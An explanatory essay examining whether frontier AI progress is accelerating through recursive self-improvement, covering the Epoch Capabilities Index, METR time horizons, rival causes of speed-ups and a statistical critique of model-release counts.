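# Testing whether frontier AI progress is accelerating or reinforcing itself

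## The claims being tested and how AI progress is measured

Frontier AI models are those that perform at or near the best level any model has reached by a given date. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have released better ones every few months since 2024, and they now use their models to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. Better models may therefore help to produce the next models sooner. This feedback is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Forecasters need to know how strong it is, because extending the past trend will underestimate progress if progress is about to speed up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, has taken up the question for this reason.

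In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the rate at which models improve "is accelerating". Their main public evidence was the length of task that a model can reliably complete, which they said had been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. They also wrote that handing AI development over to AI was speeding up the company's own work, and that compounding gains were the most likely future.

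Sceptics accept much of this but expect it to have less effect. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, agreed in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* in March 2026 that models were becoming central to building models, but he thought that friction would offset the gains and that progress would look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. Sceptics can point to a finding from the research institute Epoch AI. Using data to 1 September 2026, it found that the best score on its index of AI capability had risen in a straight line for nearly two years.

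### Three separate claims

The argument conflates three claims of increasing strength, and evidence for a weaker claim does not support a stronger one. The speed-up claim is that AI progress is faster now than it was. The causal claim is that AI is one of the reasons. The self-sustaining claim is that AI contributes enough for progress to keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power.

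Progress can speed up without any help from AI. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year on some test, then gain 15 a year after the company doubles its spending on training. Progress is 50% faster because of the extra spending. AI progress may also have sped up without AI's help in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Matheus Popst dated the speed-up to at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers real help. His date for when the tools began to help rests on anecdote, but Anthropic's records are consistent with the order he gives. Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a low single-digit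 percentage of the code that Anthropic adopted.

AI can also speed up progress without making it self-sustaining. Without AI, a hypothetical company with fixed staff and computing power would see its yearly gain shrink by a fifth each year, because it finds the easy ideas first. AI multiplies that gain, and the table compares a multiplier that grows slowly with one that grows fast.

| Year | Gain without AI | Gain if AI multiplies it by 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | Gain if AI multiplies it by 1.2, 1.6, 2.2 |
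|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 10.4 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 9.0 | 14.1 |

Whether AI's help grows quickly or slowly, progress in every year is faster than it would have been without it. But progress keeps accelerating only if the help grows quickly; otherwise the company has to keep hiring people and buying chips just to hold its pace. The two cases look identical in the first year, so a single measurement of how much AI helps cannot show whether progress is self-sustaining.

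Making researchers more productive speeds up AI progress by less than the productivity gain, since progress also needs computing power for experiments and training. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* applies this to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in spring 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had estimated that the model made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Todd reckoned that this would raise the overall rate of progress only about 1.2 times. He judged that increase too small to explain how far ahead of trend the model seemed to be on some tasks, and thought an unusually large training run or chance was a more likely explanation.

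### Level, rate and acceleration

A hypothetical test score, recorded once a year, rises from 100 to 110, 120, 130 and then 140. The score is the level, and it reaches a new high every year. The rate is the gain per year, which is always 10. Acceleration is an increase in the rate, so this score is not accelerating.

If the scores run 100, 110, 125, 145, 170, the yearly gains are 10, 15, 20 and 25, and progress is accelerating. If they run 100, 120, 135, 145, 150, the gains are 20, 15, 10 and 5, and progress is slowing, although each year still brings the best model so far. A new record shows only that the level has risen, which happens in both series.

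Exponential growth makes matters harder, because a quantity that doubles at regular intervals gains more each time. Suppose the longest task a model can do goes from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours at six-month intervals. The gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, so progress measured in hours is accelerating. The doubling time, though, stays at six months throughout. Analysts usually draw such data on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height. If h₀ is the starting length and T the doubling time, the length after time t is

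h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/T), so log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + t/T.

The second expression is a straight line with slope 1/T, which on this scale means steady exponential growth. If growth accelerates, T falls and the line gets steeper. For example, a series of 1, 2, 8 and 64 hours at six-month intervals doubles once in the first interval, twice in the second and three times in the third. Growth whose proportional rate keeps rising is called super-exponential. According to Todd, the debate in Silicon Valley in spring 2026 was whether AI progress is exponential or super-exponential.

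"Exponential" and "accelerating" are different claims, but people often use one as evidence for the other. Anthropic reports that the doubling time fell from seven months to four. Such a fall is an acceleration on the logarithmic scale, but it could be a single bend between two straight lines, which would not imply that the doubling time will fall again.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any one benchmark, or standard test, is useful only for a while, because bad and terrible models both score near 0%, and good and excellent models both score near 100%. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. To track progress for longer, it combined around 40 benchmarks into one scale, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other. The resulting Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, and was designed partly to catch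 a sudden acceleration early.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula, which comes from educational testing:

expected benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability (ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from the available results, and includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model that moves from 140 to 150 should therefore go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

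Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so the numbers have no meaning on their own. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a 10-point gain is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Results on mathematics tests give some sense of what a difference in score means. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4, at about 126, solved 92% of a set of grade-school word problems and 1% of a mock version of a hard American school competition. GPT-5, at 150, solved 87% of the competition problems and 25% of FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems, up to research level.

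Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 reasoning models in turn held the top score on the index among such models, from o1-mini at 136.6 to Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. The 12 increases averaged 2.2 points and ranged from 0.3 to 6.0. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, which is about three times as wide as the average increase. A single release is therefore weak evidence about the pace of progress.

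The index also reflects flaws in the benchmark results it combines. Developers can tune models to particular benchmarks and publish their most flattering results, though Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects independent ones to reduce these distortions. A highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, using the procedure described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Where it lacks reliable timings, it uses estimates. It then runs an AI agent (a model with tools that let it act step by step) six times on each task and fits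 a curve for the chance of success against task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also reports a shorter 80% horizon.

A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than someone who knows it well. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, since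 each has a clear goal that a program can score.

Because the horizon grows by multiplication, it is natural to describe gains as ratios. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated its figures with a larger set of 228 tasks. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Over nine months of 2025 the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 121 for o3, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, with each step multiplying it by roughly 1.5 to 2. The uncertainty is again large, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for the tasks, and METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

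The two measures can be roughly converted into each other. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on the ECI corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, the 14 points a year on Epoch's recent straight line equal 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, which is close to the four months in Anthropic's essay. The conversion is only a rule of thumb, but it suggests that the steady ECI gains and the short doubling time are largely the same finding on two scales.

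### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

The idea of recursive self-improvement is older than the term. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces it to his writings of 2001 and 2008. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of quotations, shows him applying it in 2007 to "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself. By 2013 Yudkowsky was writing about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better minds become when mental work goes into improving them. Good had predicted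 an explosion without addressing how strong this feedback would be.

People use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) and related terms inconsistently. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" cover very different ambitions, from a model revising its own answer to AI conducting AI research. METR found that some sources, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and the forum LessWrong, apply "RSI" to any case in which models' abilities feed back into improving models. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) defines it similarly loosely, as "when AI systems help train their successors", and notes that OpenAI published an account of its own research that used the initials without spelling them out.

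Lambert's definition of RSI in Interconnects is much more demanding. It requires that models can keep producing better models, that each round brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that the loop loses no efficiency as it runs. METR classifies this as requiring super-exponential growth. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". Clark has since allowed for both strict and loose definitions. A newsletter that Cunningham quotes distinguishes a "maximalist" RSI, in which an AI designs its successor on its own, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies speeds up and compounds.

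Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether RSI has begun. The loose definition is weaker than the causal claim, since AI could contribute to its successors without progress speeding up. Lambert's definition is close to the self-sustaining claim. Full autonomy describes who does the work and doesn't determine the pace of progress. A laboratory run entirely by AI could still slow down if good ideas became harder to find, and one that kept its human researchers could speed up for years. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term RSI in their models and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration" instead, meaning that AI is enough to speed up progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

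*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes a test based on work instead of calendar time. A process counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI) only if every system in the chain helps to build one that is more efficient at improving AI, so that the next step of similar size takes less work, or the same resources produce a bigger step. Progress can accelerate without passing this test. Suppose one improvement takes 100 units of work and the next comparable one takes 120, but the company has gone from doing 100 units a month to 200. The second improvement takes 18 days instead of a month, even though it requires more work.

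## Patterns that would support or refute each claim

Both sides of this debate can explain away awkward evidence, but this is harder if they say in advance which results would count against their claims. Jang notes in *Underdetermination at the frontier* that a believer in fast progress can always call a bottleneck temporary, and a sceptic can always call a success unrepresentative. Either reply may be right. Jang compares this to the astronomer Le Verrier, who twice proposed an unseen planet to explain an odd orbit. The first planet turned out to be Neptune, but the second did not exist, and Newton's theory was at fault.

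### The shape of progress

The speed-up claim is about the shape of a curve. Suppose a test score has been rising by 10 points a year. The table shows five ways it might continue, with invented numbers for the points gained each year.

| Shape | Yearly gains, years 1 to 6 | Total after 3 years | Total after 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 60 |
| One-off jump | 10, 10, 18, 10, 10, 10 | 38 | 68 |
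| Single lasting change of slope | 10, 10, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 35 | 80 |
| Steadily rising slope | 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 | 36 | 90 |
| Divergence at a finite date | 10, 14, 21, 35, 70, 210 | 45 | 360 |

The last row follows the formula a + 420/(7 − t), which goes to infinity at the end of year 7. After three years, the jump, the single change of slope and the steadily rising slope are within three points of each other. In year 4 we can tell the jump from the other two, but it takes until year 5 or 6 to tell a single change of slope from a steadily rising slope.

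A constant rate of progress counts against the speed-up claim, and so does a one-off jump if the claim is that progress is faster from now on. A single upward bend in the trend supports the speed-up claim but is little evidence of feedback, since one lasting change in how companies work could produce it. If progress is self-sustaining, the slope should keep rising even when staff and computing power stay fixed. Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves fit the public data about equally well, so it is still unclear which one is right.

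The early part of an S-curve also looks like acceleration. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) splits AI capability into component technologies and fits this model to METR's time horizons. Of the three forms it compares, an S-shaped one had by far the lowest error. That form implies a plateau soon unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models. But the paper measured the error on the data it used for fitting, so the result is weak evidence about the future. Epoch AI's index showed no plateau up to September 2026. Anthropic includes a flattening S-curve among its possible futures but considers it unlikely.

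### How long a change takes to show

If progress speeds up, scores rise above the old trend only gradually. When the pace goes from b points a year to m times that, the gap after t years is (m − 1) × b × t. The ECI has recently risen by 14 points a year, and the score of a single top model is uncertain by about 3.3 points either way. If the pace doubled, the gap would reach 3.3 points in about three months. With a 50% speed-up it would take nearly six months, and with a 20% speed-up, which is the effect Todd estimated AI assistance was having in spring 2026, about 14 months. These times are rough, because several models together show a trend more precisely than one does. But they suggest that AI could already be helping noticeably without any visible effect on the index.

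Simulations give a similar answer for large changes. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) generated artificial benchmark results in which progress suddenly sped up. They fitted a line with one breakpoint to the frontier models and checked whether the slope rose enough to flag an acceleration. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long.

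The method also raises many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If there is a 20% chance beforehand that progress has doubled its pace, and the method never misses a real doubling, an alarm raises that chance to only about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

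Real data are often sparser than simulated data. METR suggested in its original time-horizon report that progress might have sped up in 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that estimate rested on six data points. Results from later models supported it, but six points could not have distinguished a lasting speedup from a one-time jump.

### Rival causes of a speed-up

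At least five things could make frontier models appear to improve faster, so even a clear bend in the trend would not identify the cause. These possible causes differ in when the change should start, how long it should last and which companies should show it.

| Cause | Timing | Persistence | Differences between companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training compute | When a model from an unusually large training run comes out | A jump, unless compute keeps growing faster than before | Largest at companies that bought the most chips |
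| More staff and money | Some time after the hiring or fundraising | As long as inputs keep growing faster than before | Largest at companies that raised the most |
| New training method | Soon after the method appears | Until companies have scaled it up fully | Small, once rivals copy the method |
| Decision to release more often | At once | A small one-off rise in the public frontier, then the old rate | Only at companies that changed their policy |
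| AI assistance | After AI tools become useful to researchers | Grows as the tools improve, unless a bottleneck intervenes | Largest at companies with the best internal AI |

**Compute, staff and money.** Growth in these inputs is already part of the old trend. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010, and that staff at frontier companies grew two to three times a year between 2023 and 2025. Ho and colleagues model capability as

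C = k log F + b,

where F is training compute, k is the benefit from more of it, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Because of the logarithm, a company that quadruples its compute every year gets the same boost every year. Compute therefore explains a lasting speed-up only if it starts growing by a larger factor.

The formula lets an analyst subtract the contribution of compute, but the estimate of what remains is very uncertain. On the scale used in that paper, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms alone would have added between 0.1 and 0.5 units, or roughly a fifth to nine-tenths of the total. An extra 20% from AI assistance would be hard to detect within that range.

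For a single surprising model, the next releases are more informative. Todd noted that Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it is about five times as large. If its lead came from an unusually large training run, later models should fall back towards the trend, because Anthropic cannot scale up that much every few months. If the model has instead learned general skills for long tasks, or if AI is making researchers much more productive, later models should stay ahead of the trend.

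**A new training method.** Reasoning models depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and its developers reward successful attempts. Companies started with little of it and could expand it quickly. Suppose a company's total compute quadruples each year while the share for reinforcement learning goes from 1% to 10% to 50% and then stays there. Compute for reinforcement learning grows 40-fold in the first year and 20-fold in the second, but only fourfold in the third. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, and Popst argued that the acceleration might be temporary. The method's effect is hard to isolate because heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing power per answer arrived within a few months of each other.

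**Releasing more often.** Suppose a company's best internal model improves steadily by 12 points a year. If the company releases once a year, its public model is on average six months, or 6 points, behind. If it switches to monthly releases, the average lag falls to half a point. The public score therefore gains an extra 5.5 points on average during the switch, then rises by 12 points a year as before. The number of releases per year increases twelvefold even though research is no faster. This pattern can be distinguished from faster research because each release brings a smaller improvement.

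**AI assistance.** This explanation predicts the most specific timing. Code merged per engineer at Anthropic was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and climbed faster in 2026. If that reflects when AI became useful, the effect of AI assistance on models should appear in 2025 at the earliest, after a delay for building the next model, and should be stronger in 2026. The 2024 speed-up came too early to support this explanation, so the evidence has to come from another speed-up after it.

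AI assistance should also help some kinds of research more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains in work whose results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. More money or staff would not obviously produce that pattern.

### Comparing companies

If AI assistance matters, the companies with the strongest internal AI should pull ahead. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) quotes Ethan Mollick, who claimed to see this in Anthropic and OpenAI releasing products faster. Comparing companies removes the effect of causes they share. Suppose company A has excellent internal AI and its yearly gain rises from 10 points to 16, while company B has weaker AI and its gain rises from 10 to 13. Cheaper chips and published methods help both companies, so B's 3-point increase indicates how much A's yearly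 gain would have risen anyway. The other 3 points of A's increase may be due to its better AI.

This works only if the companies are otherwise alike, which they aren't. A company with the best AI probably also has more money, more chips and better researchers, all of which would widen the gap. SwiftAlerts acknowledges that funding, better management or a decision to ship more could explain more frequent releases.

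Other problems hide a real effect. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their coding agents, so a rival can use nearly the same tools. Suppose 5 of A's 6 extra points come from AI, and 2 of B's 3 come from AI it buys from A. The comparison still gives 3 points, which misses 2 of the 5 points that AI added to A. A's only exclusive advantage from AI is how much better its unreleased models are than those on sale, and that advantage lasts only until it releases them.

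Researchers who change companies can also widen the gap by joining the leader, or narrow it by bringing methods from one company to another. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer architecture, joined OpenAI.

The exchange of ideas can make feedback strong across the industry while no company pulls ahead. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one for an epidemic. The effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and fades if it is below 1. Suppose each of three companies gets 0.6 from its own improvements and 0.3 from those of each rival. Each company alone would be below 1, but the three together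 would reach 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.2. All three would accelerate at the same rate, so comparing them would not reveal the feedback.

The leading companies have stayed close. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found the top ten models within about 0.2 units of each other, or four to five months of progress at the usual rate. Globaia, a tracker that uses Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes of the leading company since March 2023. This is evidence that no company has had a runaway private advantage so far. It is much weaker evidence against AI assistance, which may be helping all of them.

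### What would refute each claim

The speed-up claim fails if the rate of progress stays in its old range for longer than it would take to detect the claimed change. A year of data should be plenty to test a claimed doubling of the rate on the ECI, but it is not enough to test a claimed 20% speed-up. Analysts need to choose the scale in advance, since otherwise they can keep trying scales until one shows a speed-up.

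The causal claim fails for any speed-up that began before researchers had useful AI tools. It would also be seriously weakened if faster growth in compute and staff accounted for the whole speed-up, or if good experiments found that AI did not help researchers produce more.

A constant rate of progress does not refute the causal claim. In the earlier example of a company with fixed resources, yearly gains without AI would shrink by a fifth each time, from 10 points to 8, 6.4 and 5.1. If AI multiplies output in those years by 1, 1.25, 1.56 and 1.95, the company gains 10 points every year. AI nearly doubles the company's gain in the fourth year, but its scores still rise in a straight line. To detect the effect, an analyst would need to know how fast the company would have improved without AI, which no public score measures.

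Cunningham and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of algorithmic efficiency. Suppose efficiency rises by 1% while staff and compute stay fixed. If the flow of new improvements then increases by less than 1%, growth fizzles out. If it increases by exactly 1%, growth stays exponential, and if it increases by more, growth accelerates. Better AI can help produce the next improvement in all three cases.

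A bottleneck can also keep the rate of progress flat. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) points out that AI could do most research tasks while progress was still limited by one human activity, such as setting the research direction. Automating that activity might speed progress up dramatically, so steady progress today is only limited evidence that it will stay steady.

The self-sustaining claim is the hardest to test, because fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Burtsev's reproduction number is

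R = χa/σ,

where a is how much better AI raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and integration into the next model, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. In the simplest version of the model, more staff or compute speeds up progress without changing R. In one illustrative scenario with R always below 1, AI's help still brings human-level AI forward from 24 years away to about 21.

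An R above 1 can also go unnoticed because the growth it produces can be slow. However much research a company does, the effect of a small improvement cannot grow faster than ln(R)/τ per year, where τ is the delay before a better model helps to build the next one. If that delay is half a year, the effect takes at least 3.6 years to double when R is 1.1, but could double every six months when R is 2.

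A direct test would be to hold staff and computing power fixed and check whether progress kept accelerating. Companies keep adding both, so analysts must instead estimate the feedback over several generations of models. If gains in research productivity repeatedly fail to offset the growing difficulty of research, the self-sustaining claim is false for that period. It could still become true later if AI's contribution grew.

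A brief success would not settle the question either, because Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of model development and then has little left to improve there. Suppose training a model requires two steps that each use 50 units of compute. If AI cuts the compute for one step to a tenth, the total falls from 100 to 55, and further work on that step can't bring the total below 50.

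### What companies could measure

Public scores can't distinguish between these cases, so the most useful evidence would come from inside companies. Chan and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation GovAI, proposed 14 metrics for AI's role in research and human oversight of it. Six of these are most directly relevant to the causes of a speed-up.

| Metric | What growing AI assistance should do | What else could do the same |
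|---|---|---|
| Training compute needed for a given score | Make it fall faster | Better data, or methods that work best at large scale |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | Raise them | Novelty, or changed expectations |
| How researchers spend their time | Shift it from doing research to directing and checking AI | New company priorities |
| Number of researchers | Reduce how many a project needs | Funding cycles or the job market |
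| Compute by type of use | Raise the share for running AI agents internally | Changes in customer demand or efficiency |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Raise it | Larger training runs or dearer chips |

No single metric is enough to test these claims. For example, a company that spends $60 million on research compute and $40 million on everything else has a compute share of 60%. If it doubles only its compute spending, the share rises to 75%, whether the money goes on AI agents that do research or on a bigger training run. A breakdown of compute by use would distinguish the two. Headcount is also ambiguous, since a company may hire more people while AI makes each of them more valuable.

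Surveys are the easiest of the six to run, but they need careful design. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, recommended larger samples, finer answer options and different framing for the company's staff surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for a substantial acceleration before full automation. A company that checks only whether AI can replace its researchers could miss that acceleration.

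Most of the 14 metrics register automation only after it has happened, and outsiders would struggle to verify them. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent groups collect some of the data, and that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported some such measures, including staff productivity and, at OpenAI, experiment speed. Neither company has said what value of any metric would lead it to limit the automation of its research.

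## Counting model releases

On 19 June 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, proposed a test of self-improvement that needs no inside information. Mollick (2026) wrote that if AI can help to improve AI even slightly, companies should ship models more often, as well as more products and more harnesses (the software that connects a model to tools and manages its work). He thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but nowhere else, not even at companies that had seemed to be catching up the year before.

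Others had already treated frequent updates as a sign of faster progress. Marginal Revolution's *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (2026), a February post on an economics blog, described a hypothetical company that starts updating its model every month once AI does most of the programming, and concluded that improvement might become five to ten times as fast. This assumes that a monthly update brings as much progress as a yearly one did. The post also noted that lawyers must approve each release and marketers must plan it, so the number of releases depends on more than research.

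SwiftAlerts tested Mollick's claim the next day by counting releases at five companies over the 14 quarters from the first quarter of 2023 to the second quarter of 2026. A release had to be a distinct, publicly available flagship model or a major new version. The rule excludes "point releases and minor checkpoints", but the list includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5, so someone had to judge which point releases were major. SwiftAlerts acknowledged that other people would classify releases differently. It counted only models, so it did not test Mollick's claim about products and harnesses.

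The first two columns of figures below are SwiftAlerts' counts, and the other two follow from them.

| Company | Releases in 14 quarters | Releases in the last 4 quarters | Releases per year in the 10 quarters before | Recent rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Google | 8 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 | 2.8 | 0 |
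| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

SwiftAlerts concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI were accelerating and the other three were not, although Google's rate rose by a larger factor than either of theirs. It set Google apart because Google's releases came in a late burst after a nearly flat 2025. SwiftAlerts also wrote that Anthropic's rate had roughly tripled, which is true only if measured from a low point of about two releases a year. Anthropic's average over the whole earlier period was 2.8. DeepSeek's "steady quarterly cadence" does not match its total of five releases in 14 quarters, or about one every eight months.

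The zero for Meta is doubtful too. SwiftAlerts wrote that Meta had not shipped a frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Muse Spark scored 152.6 on Epoch AI's ECI, roughly where the frontier had been five months earlier. SwiftAlerts counted DeepSeek's V4, which came out two weeks after Muse Spark and scored 149.2, so it would be inconsistent to leave out Muse Spark for being behind the frontier.

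### Cumulative counts, windows and gaps

Let N(t) be the number of releases from a start date up to date t. This is the cumulative count. The trailing-window rate over the last w years is

R(t) = (N(t) − N(t − w)) / w.

For Anthropic, with a window of one year, this is (13 − 7)/1 = 6 releases a year.

A cumulative count can only rise or stay level, so a rising line is no evidence of acceleration. If one company releases 1, 2, 4 and 6 models in successive years and another releases 6, 4, 2 and 1, both totals rise every year and end at 13, but the second company has slowed down sharply. Acceleration would make the line steeper over time, which is hard to judge by eye when a company has released only a dozen models. SwiftAlerts gave the same warning and added a chart of four-quarter rates.

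The trailing-window rate shows changes of pace more directly, but with a delay. If a company switches overnight from two evenly spaced releases a year to six, its four-quarter rate will be 3 after one quarter, then 4, 5 and finally 6. The chart will show a year of steady acceleration, even though the company changed its pace only once.

The rate also changes abruptly when an old release drops out of the window. Llama 4 came out in the second quarter of 2025, so it counted towards Meta's four-quarter rate through the first quarter of 2026. The rate fell to zero in the next quarter, even though Meta launched Muse Spark that quarter.

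A short window responds faster than a long one but depends more on individual releases. Epoch AI's table of ECI scores gives each model's launch date, so it can show how much the choice of window matters. The figures below give the yearly launch rate at the end of June 2026, counting listed models that a company launched on the same day as one launch.

| Window | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
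| 3 months | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 months | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 12 months | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 24 months | 6.5 | 10 | 9 |

Anthropic's rate is 16 launches a year over the shortest window and 6.5 over the longest. The three-month rate would have been 12 if the window had ended one day earlier, before Claude Sonnet 5 launched on 30 June. OpenAI's rate hardly depends on the window, because its launches were spread fairly evenly over the two years.

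Gaps between releases are a third measure. If tᵢ is the date of the i-th release, the gap before it is tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁, and shrinking gaps mean more frequent releases. Measuring gaps doesn't require choosing a time window and preserves the order of releases, so it can reveal changes that don't show up in an annual total. But an average of only a few gaps is imprecise. If releases come at random at a constant rate, the average of five gaps will typically be off by about 45%.

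Averages of the gaps between releases also leave out the time since the latest release. In autumn 2026, LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker* listed an average gap of nine days for Anthropic, whose latest release was 30 days old. A company that stopped releasing models would keep the same average until its old releases dropped out of the data.

### Testing the counts against a constant rate

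Random events bunch together, so six releases in a year may mean nothing even if the company used to average three. To see how likely that is, suppose a company releases models at a constant average rate, and each release is independent of the others. Each of its releases in the 14 quarters then has a 4/14 chance of falling in the last four. If the company made n releases in total, the chance that at least k of them fall there is

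P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to n,

where p = 4/14 and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j releases out of n. SwiftAlerts' counts give these results for the four companies with a recent release.

| Company | Expected in the last 4 quarters | Observed | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.7 | 6 of 13 | 14% |
| OpenAI | 3.1 | 5 of 11 | 18% |
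| Google | 2.3 | 4 of 8 | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 1.4 | 2 of 5 | 44% |

None of these probabilities is below 5%, the common threshold for rejecting chance. OpenAI and Google are almost level, so the counts don't justify putting OpenAI in the accelerating group and leaving Google out. Meta's count of zero recent releases would happen by chance 9% of the time. With Muse Spark included, Meta has one recent release out of eight, and one or fewer would happen by chance 28% of the time.

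Combining companies gives a more precise test, but the result depends on which companies are included. Anthropic and OpenAI together made 11 of their 24 releases in the last four quarters, which would have a 5% chance of happening if the release rate were constant. Adding Google brings the count to 15 of 32 and the chance to 2%. Adding Meta and DeepSeek as well brings them to 17 of 44 and 10%. An analyst who combines only the companies that seem to be speeding up will get a low probability even if release rates haven't changed.

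Mollick's claim was about a difference between companies, which is a separate question. Anthropic and OpenAI made 11 of the 17 recent releases. If those 17 were drawn at random from all 44 releases, the two companies would have at least 11 of them 22% of the time. This is weak evidence of a difference, and most of it comes from the disputed count of zero recent releases for Meta.

These figures overstate the evidence for the claim, because Mollick had seen the run of releases before he made it. A window that ends just after someone notices a burst is likely to contain one. Even if all five companies released models at constant rates, there would be up to a 52% chance that at least one would produce a result as unusual as Anthropic's. Choosing the start date and length of the window gives an analyst still more ways to find a pattern.

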